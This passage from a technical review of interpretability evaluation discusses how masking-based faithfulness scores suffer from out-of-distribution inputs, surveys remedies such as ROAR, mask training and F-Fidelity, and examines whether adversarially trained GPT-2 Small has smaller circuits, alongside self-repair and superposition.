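Removal scores assume that masking a word only removes the evidence in that word. But if a classifier's training data contained nothing like a text full of placeholders, its output may change because the input is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, rather than because evidence is missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a classifier's output on such inputs depends partly on the random starting values used in its training. If so, two classifiers that agree on every ordinary text can get different removal scores for reasons unrelated to what they learned from the data.

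### A film review with one word left

Crothers and colleagues illustrate the problem with a phrase from SST-2, "The beautiful images and solemn words", which a classifier correctly labels as positive. They removed the phrase's words in the order given by integrated gradients, once by masking and once by deleting. The table shows the probability of the positive class in percent.

| Word removed | Masking | Deleting |
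|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| "beautiful" | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| "images" | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| "solemn" | 71.7 | 88.0 |
| "The" | 86.0 | 94.2 |
| "and" | 94.8 | 94.6 |

After three masks, the probability of a positive review is down to 71.7 percent. Masking "The" and "and" as well leaves only the word "words", yet the probability rises by 23 points to almost 95 percent. Neither masked word indicates whether the film is good, so if the earlier drop had come only from the loss of praise, masking them should not have reversed it.

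Flip fidelity is 0 for this phrase with either kind of removal, because the classifier's answer never changes. AOPC over the five steps is 9.8 points with masking and 4.7 with deleting, so masking about doubles the score for the same classifier and explanation. A defender could reply that this classifier may treat "The" and "and" as weak signs of a negative review, and one phrase can't rule that out.

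### How far masks move a text

Crothers and colleagues also checked whether masked texts have unusual representations inside the network. They represented each text with an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, by averaging the outputs of the second-to-last layer over all the tokens. They averaged the embeddings of the intact texts to find the center of each dataset, then masked tokens in order of importance and used cosine similarity to measure how far the embeddings moved. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

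On all four datasets, the embeddings moved further from the original center as the number of masks grew. They also became more alike, probably because the texts increasingly consisted of one repeated placeholder. With half of the average text length masked, the center of the climate tweet embeddings shifted by 0.46 for BERT and 0.34 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's embeddings also moved less on the Wikipedia comments, which may explain why its prediction so rarely changed there.

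The problem is worst for short texts. The SST-2 texts averaged 12.25 tokens and the Wikipedia comments 97.22, so two masks cover about 16 percent of a typical SST-2 text but only about 2 percent of a typical comment. Crothers and colleagues plotted both sets with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep neighboring points together. Two masks moved the SST-2 texts far outside the cloud of intact ones but had little effect on the Wikipedia comments. Long texts can still have the same problem, because a tester usually has to mask a large part of them to change the model's answer.

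The plots show that the network represents masked texts differently, but they can't prove that its answers to those texts are unreliable. UMAP is designed to preserve neighborhoods, so the width of a gap on the plot is a poor guide to distance in the original 768 dimensions. An embedding should also move when masking changes a text's meaning, since "a film" and "a superb film" are different reviews. The network could also represent a missing word as missing and still give a sensible answer.

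### Retraining after removal

Evidence from images shows more directly that unfamiliar inputs can distort a removal test. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New ResNet-50s trained on photographs damaged the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the pictures, but the original network could not use it. Newer networks may cope better with missing pixels.

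Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of them with the average color.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset and average their test accuracy.
4. Compare the result with that of a random ranking. The better the explanation, the further accuracy should fall.

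Gradients and integrated gradients both appeared to find important pixels when the model was not retrained, but they did no better than a random ranking when it was. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps from 15 noisy copies of each picture, did far better.

Like DiffROAR, ROAR avoids penalizing robust networks, because new networks make the predictions. But retraining also changes the model being explained, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Their own test on artificial data shows why this matters. They generated points with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information about the label, and all 16 shared a common source of noise. A version with two inputs shows the effect:

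x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

A model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. The second input alone carries no information about the label, but the model depends on it to cancel the noise. In the 16-input version, removing the 12 uninformative inputs quickly lowered the original model's accuracy, while retrained models lost no accuracy because they could cancel the noise using the four remaining inputs. Hooker and colleagues count the original model's drop in accuracy as a failure of the ordinary test. They are right if the test is meant to find which inputs carry information about the label, but the ordinary test comes closer than retraining to showing which inputs the original model relied on.

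Retraining doesn't solve the problem of backups either. When two regions of a picture carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the answer. If an explanation marks exactly the pixels that show a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole that a new network can learn to recognize.

The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias toward blurry attribution maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* used ROAD to compare standard and adversarially trained networks. This bias could distort such a comparison if one network's maps are smoother than the other's.

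### Training with masks

Developers can also make masked inputs familiar before the test. Hase, Xie and Bansal train classifiers on both intact texts and copies with randomly removed tokens, giving each copy the label of the original. Suppose 60 percent of the training reviews that shrink to "a … film" are positive. Training then teaches the classifier to treat the placeholder as an unknown word and pushes its positive probability for that fragment toward 0.60, the best prediction available.

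In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extend this to any number of missing tokens. They leave half the texts in each training batch intact. For each of the others, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 100 percent and mask that share of the tokens at random. RoBERTa models trained this way on 16 datasets performed as well as ordinary models on intact texts, though they needed more passes through the data.

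The benefit was clearest when every token was masked. Only the length of the text then remains, so a sensible classifier should do at least as well as one that always picks the most common class. Ordinary RoBERTa models fell short of that level, but the mask-trained ones reached it. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also ran a statistical test that compares the network's internal values on texts masked according to an explanation with its values on randomly masked texts. Only the mask-trained models consistently passed, apart from a few datasets at 100 percent masking. A pass means the test found nothing unusual, which doesn't prove the inputs were familiar.

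One way to score an explanation is to mask the top-ranked tokens in steps, recompute the attributions after each step, and measure the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking. On SST-2, the area was 12.2 points for gradients and 56.4 for a beam search that optimizes the score directly. If a model reacts strongly to any missing word, both curves drop, so some of the effect of its general fragility cancels out. But a redundant model can still score low, because it may lose little performance whichever words are masked first.

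Unlike ROAR, this procedure scores the model that people will use, if the developer deploys the mask-trained version. A researcher comparing two existing models would have to replace both with mask-trained versions. The ranking could then change, because Hase, Xie and Bansal found that mask-trained models often score worse than standard ones on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They warn against concluding that standard models are easier to explain.

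The film-review example suggests one reason for the worse sufficiency scores. Keeping only "words", the lowest-ranked word in the phrase, would lower the standard classifier's probability by just 4.3 points, which is a good sufficiency score even though the explanation is useless. A mask-trained classifier should be much less confident about that fragment, so its probability would fall further and its score would be worse. Comparing their raw scores would therefore reward the standard classifier for misplaced confidence.

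These experiments used RoBERTa, and the method does not transfer directly to models that generate text from left to right. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar expected adding masks to such models to be harder. Steerling-8B's developers have since applied a similar requirement to a much larger language model.

### Fine-tuning a copy

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, leave the original model alone and fine-tune a copy on inputs with random parts removed. The tester then removes a random selection of the parts that the explanation marks as important, and never more than the copy met in fine-tuning. If the explanation marks s of the N parts of an input, the number removed is

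min(α × s, β × N)

where α is the share of the marked parts that the tester would like to remove and β is the largest share of the whole input that fine-tuning removed. With 1,000 pixels, 400 of them marked, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the tester removes 100 pixels instead of 200. The score is the average fall in accuracy. Because the fine-tuning masks are random, they can't leak the answer as ROAR's can, and one copy serves for testing every explanation method.

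To check the score, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from established methods and mixed in more and more noise, which gave them a known order from best to worst. The table shows how well four tests recovered that order for image networks when they removed the most important pixels first. A perfect ranking gets 1 and an exactly reversed one gets −1. (The study uses the opposite sign.)

| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, GradCAM | Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny-ImageNet, GradCAM |
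|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the GradCAM maps in nearly the reverse of the correct order. But with an older recurrent network on the text dataset SST-2, ordinary removal already recovered the correct order perfectly, so unfamiliar inputs don't always spoil a comparison of explanations on one model.

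Zheng and colleagues designed F-Fidelity to rank explanations. It would not settle a comparison between models, because fine-tuning with masks may remove the fragility that distinguished one model from the other. The limit on removal also penalizes robustness in a new way. If the fine-tuned copy keeps its answer whichever 100 pixels the tester removes, every explanation in the example above scores 0.

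### Settings that decide the winner

All of these tests still require someone to choose what replaces the missing parts. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) show how much such choices matter in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They scored three attribution methods by the area under the output curve (lower is better), using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs.

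| Method | Noise as replacement | Blur as replacement |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradients | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Researchers commonly replace the masked parts of an image with either noise or blur, but gradients win with noise and LRP wins with blur. Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched 18 combinations of settings for the one that most favored a chosen method. On chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win. In a test on only 100 ImageNet photographs, gradients stayed in first place, but changing the settings shrank their lead over SHAP from 3.79 points to 0.45.

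Their remedy is to rank the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and average the ranks. This leaves less room for manipulation, but it takes a lot of computation, and someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable. Researchers could do the same when comparing models, where the choice of settings may matter even more because two models can react differently to the same replacement.

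The choice of score matters too. In an example from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022), LIME's explanation of a film review ranked first of four on the share of tokens needed to flip the answer and last on sufficiency. Chan and colleagues also measured how often each score rates a real explanation above a random one. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did well, while the scores based on flips did worst. Part of the reason may be that a real and a random explanation tie when neither changes the answer, and a tie counts as a failure. If so, flip-based scores are least informative for the most robust models.

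### Explaining successful attacks

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, avoid masked test inputs altogether. They attack a text until the classifier changes its answer, then compare the explanations before and after. They reason that a faithful explanation should change because the model's reasons must have changed. Boopathy and colleagues' theorem supports this premise for attributions that add up to the model's score. The distance between the two explanations is

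d = (1 − τ)/2

where τ is a rank correlation that can handle texts with different tokens. The distance is 0 for identical rankings, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for reversed ones.

Manna and Sett used three kinds of attack: synonyms, changes to characters, and swaps of details such as names and numbers. They kept only attacked texts on which the classifier was at least 70 percent confident. These are the results for BERT on SST-2:

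| Method | Comprehensiveness | Distance, synonyms | Distance, characters | Distance, names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Gradients | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Gradients × input | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

LIME and SHAP do well on both tests. Gradients beat gradients multiplied by the input on comprehensiveness but barely respond to attacks.

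Manna and Sett present their test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A random explanation, for example, would produce two unrelated rankings with an average distance of about 0.5, close to integrated gradients and far above plain gradients. High distances can also arise automatically. With two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so if an explanation always concerns the predicted class, every contribution changes sign when the prediction flips, even if the model treats each word much as before. Methods that record only the size of a contribution would not show this reversal.

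This approach is useful for comparing models because it doesn't lower a model's score for resisting an attack. But it can use only texts on which an attack succeeded. A robust model would have few such texts, and they would be the ones on which it was least robust.

### When the answer should stay the same

Better masks can prevent changes that the placeholder itself causes, but they can't help when the classifier should keep its answer, as it should for the harmless 91 percent of the Wikipedia comments. Even if the tester masks a whole comment, the best answer for a classifier that handles missing words perfectly is still "non-toxic", with a probability of about 0.91, so nearly all the harmless comments score 0 on flip fidelity.

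Even if it scored 1 on every toxic comment, this ideal classifier would average only about 0.09. Crothers and colleagues' BERT scored 0.304 on the same dataset, so training BERT to handle masks correctly should lower its score. Retraining after removal would not help much either, because a new network trained on completely masked comments could still be right 91 percent of the time by always answering "non-toxic".

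## Whether robust language models have smaller circuits

Researchers can count how many pieces of a model they need to reproduce its behavior, instead of removing parts of the input. If adversarial training reduced that number, robust models would be easier to understand by a measure that doesn't depend on removal scores. The readable gradient maps of robust image networks don't show whether it does, because they show what an output is sensitive to, not how the network computes it. A 2026 experiment on a small language model counted the pieces, but two ways of summarizing its results rank the standard and robust models in opposite orders.

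### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces a particular behavior. The best-studied example comes from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The model contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and other blocks that process the information at each position. A circuit for this task is a subset of these components or of the connections between them, called edges.

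Circuit faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behavior the circuit reproduces. The tester runs the original prompt through the circuit and fills the rest of the network with activity from a corrupted prompt, such as one with the two names swapped. Let m be the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. Then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(corrupted)) / (m(full model) − m(corrupted))

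If m is 3 for the full model, −3 for the corrupted prompt and 2.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 5.4/6 = 0.90. The tester keeps the important part and replaces the rest, so the test is more like sufficiency and Insertion than like AOPC.

As with removal scores, the result depends on what the tester puts in place of the missing parts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They also showed that seemingly minor changes can greatly alter a circuit's score. For example, if the replacement activity comes from a prompt with swapped names, it favors the wrong name, and the circuit has to counteract that bias. Activity from a prompt with three unrelated names doesn't create this bias.

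### A matched pair of models

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Adam Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small from one checkpoint in two ways, using the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. The standard version was trained to predict the next token on ordinary text, while the robust version was trained to predict it on both ordinary and attacked text, weighted equally. The attacks shifted the tokens' embeddings by up to 10 percent of the average embedding's length, without replacing any words.

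After training, an attack of this kind raised the standard model's prediction loss by 1.642 and the robust model's by 0.362. Both models still ranked the correct name higher in more than 99 percent of 1,000 indirect-object prompts, so one model being worse at the task can't easily explain a difference between their circuits. The study did not test the models against synonyms or misspellings.

Elimadi first compared the models using sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognize. Each autoencoder had 12,288 features, of which about 32 were active per token.

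On the indirect-object prompts, the robust model had 1,196 active features at the relevant positions, 26 percent fewer than the standard model's 1,612. It also needed fewer features to account for 90 percent of the total attribution, 276 against 343, although these were a slightly larger share of its active features. Elimadi found differences in the same direction after retraining the autoencoders with other random seeds.

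A shorter list of features leaves a researcher less to inspect, but the features may not be the right units for explaining the model. In *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods for language models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoder features were no better than the raw dimensions of a model's activations for locating the variables the model uses. Counting edges avoids this problem because it doesn't involve an autoencoder.

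### Opposite rankings from the same curves

Elimadi used gradients to estimate the importance of all 32,491 edges, then used 200 prompts to test circuits made of the top 1, 2, 4 and so on edges, up to the whole network. The table shows the faithfulness of the larger circuits.

| Edges kept | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
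| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The area under the curves favors the standard model, 0.87 to 0.60. Which model needs fewer edges to reach a given level of faithfulness depends on the level. At 70 percent, the standard model needs fewer, 512 against 1,000. At 80 and 85 percent, both need 1,000. The robust model needs fewer at 90 percent, 1,000 against 4,000, and at 95 percent, 2,000 against 16,000.

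Both summaries are correct, because the curves cross. The standard model does better with 128 to 512 edges, and the robust model does better from 1,000 edges until both reach 1. The area favors the standard model because the study measured it on a logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling of the edge count the same width. Circuits of 1 to 512 edges therefore take up 60 percent of the axis, although 512 edges are less than 2 percent of the network. The standard model gains 0.38 over that range and loses 0.11 over the rest, so it ends 0.27 ahead.

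On a linear axis, the published values give areas of about 0.96 for the robust model and 0.94 for the standard one, so the ranking reverses. Mueller and colleagues define their own area score on a linear axis, using the share of edges kept. They designed it to compare methods of finding circuits, not models.

The areas of 0.87 and 0.60 are also less than a tenth of the maximum, which is about 10.4 on the logarithmic axis. Faithfulness falls as low as −1.08 for the smallest circuits, and these negative values cancel most of the area. A negative value means that the circuit did worse than the fully corrupted network, possibly because the ranking ignored whether an edge helped or hurt the correct name. The area therefore depends heavily on circuits that nobody would accept as an explanation. The edge count at high faithfulness is a better guide for a researcher who wants a circuit that reproduces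 the model's behavior, and Elimadi bases the claim about circuit size on it.

### How firm the edge counts are

The fourfold and eightfold differences are less exact than they appear. The standard model's curve is nearly flat around 90 percent, so lowering the threshold to 88 percent would halve the number of edges it needs, from 4,000 to 2,000. The robust model's curve dips from 97 percent at 2,000 edges to 92 percent at 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95 percent as more edges were added, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and its advantage would shrink from eightfold to twofold.

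The tested circuit sizes are also far apart. A count of 4,000 means only that the circuit with 2,000 edges fell short, so the true advantage at 90 percent could be anywhere from about twofold to almost eightfold.

Five other robust versions, trained with weaker attacks or with less weight on attacked text, also needed fewer edges than the standard model at 90 and 95 percent. But all five were compared with the same standard model, so a chance oddity in that model would affect every comparison. A second pair of models, trained on different web text, is therefore more informative. The robust model in that pair needed 1,000 edges at 90 percent and 2,000 at 95 percent, while the standard model needed 4,000 and 8,000. Elimadi did not repeat the standard training with other random seeds or draw new sets of prompts, so nobody knows how much these counts vary by chance.

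The two models performed similarly only on the indirect-object task. On a second task, in which the model had to choose an end year later than a given start year, the robust model's circuit needed 2,000 edges to reach 95 percent faithfulness and the standard model's needed 8,000. But the robust model was worse at this task, scoring 0.442 against 0.671 on a scale from −1 to 1, and its circuit may be smaller because it does less. GPT-2 Small is also tiny compared with the models people use in 2026, so this first test of the idea is a poor guide to them.

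### Self-repair

Removing components to find circuits can also understate what they contribute, because later components often make up part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score for the correct token, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up 0.3, so the test measures less than half of the head's contribution. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described self-repair for whole layers of attention heads, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found it for single heads in several families of models. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original contribution.

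The indirect-object circuit is a clear case. According to Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, three heads in GPT-2 Small help write the correct name, yet removing all three lowers the model's margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. To find such backups, they compare the effect of removing each head under two conditions:

backup score = effect with the main heads removed − effect in the intact model

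A backup head gets a high score because it matters much more once the main heads are removed. On this circuit, the method ranked a known backup above another head about 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are usually not dormant backups that switch on. They varied the strength λ of the signal from an important component, from 1 in the intact model through 0, where the signal no longer distinguishes the answers, to −1, where it is reversed. The contribution of a later component roughly followed a straight line:

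contribution = own + γ × λ

When γ is negative, the later component is a counterweight. With own = 1 and γ = −3, it lowers the correct answer's lead by 2 in the intact model and raises it by 1 when λ is 0. The component responds to its input in the same way in both cases, even though the change looks like a repair. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. Common ways of removing a component set λ to different values, which may be one reason studies measure different amounts of repair.

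Self-repair could affect the comparison between the standard and robust models, and edge counts wouldn't show it. A network with several routes to the same answer can have a small circuit that is enough to produce that answer, just as the toy models with backups got better sufficiency scores. If adversarial training added such routes, the robust model's circuit might be small because it leaves most of them out. It would then describe how the model can produce the answer but not what happens when part of the circuit fails.

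Elimadi checked for self-repair by using Gong and colleagues' method to add backups to both models' circuits. The standard model kept its lead on the area score. But these circuits contained only 10 to 14 of the network's 156 components and stayed far below 85 percent faithfulness, so the check doesn't show whether redundancy explains the robust model's smaller circuits at 90 and 95 percent faithfulness.

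### Overlapping features and adversarial weakness

The drop in autoencoder features fits a theory about why adversarial examples exist. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions in its internal activity. Researchers call this superposition. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, scaled to length 1, then the network reads feature j as

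aⱼ + Σ aᵢ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, summed over all other features i

The sum is interference, which is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 50 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, feature j appears to rise by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, although feature j itself has not changed.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the theory on toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks whose features overlapped more were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In ResNet-18 image networks, autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately than those of standard versions, which suggests less overlap but doesn't measure it directly.

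Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed that overlap between features can be enough to make a model vulnerable to attacks. When they gave a toy classifier as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. In vision transformers, the overlap between classes predicted the pattern of successful attacks well when the final layers were narrow but poorly when they were wide. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the vision transformer result is a correlation, and Stevinson and colleagues say that overlap is not a necessary cause of vulnerability.

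The number of features may drop because adversarial training discards those that an attacker can easily alter. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) built toy data with 30 strong and 70 weak features, and the adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. The design made this outcome likely, since the attacks were several times larger than any weak feature and a network gained little by keeping the weak features.

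The main evidence against a general rule comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They estimate the number of features in a layer from each autoencoder feature's share pᵢ of the total activity:

effective features = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active features count as 4, but if one of them dominates, they count as little more than 1. By this measure, adversarial training could as much as double the number of features in image networks that distinguished two classes, and cut it by up to 60 percent in networks that distinguished ten. Very narrow networks lost features on every task, while wide ones gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18, the number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late layers.

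Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. If the same holds for language models, the 26 percent reduction in GPT-2 Small may not occur in larger models, which could have spare capacity to add features as they become more robust.
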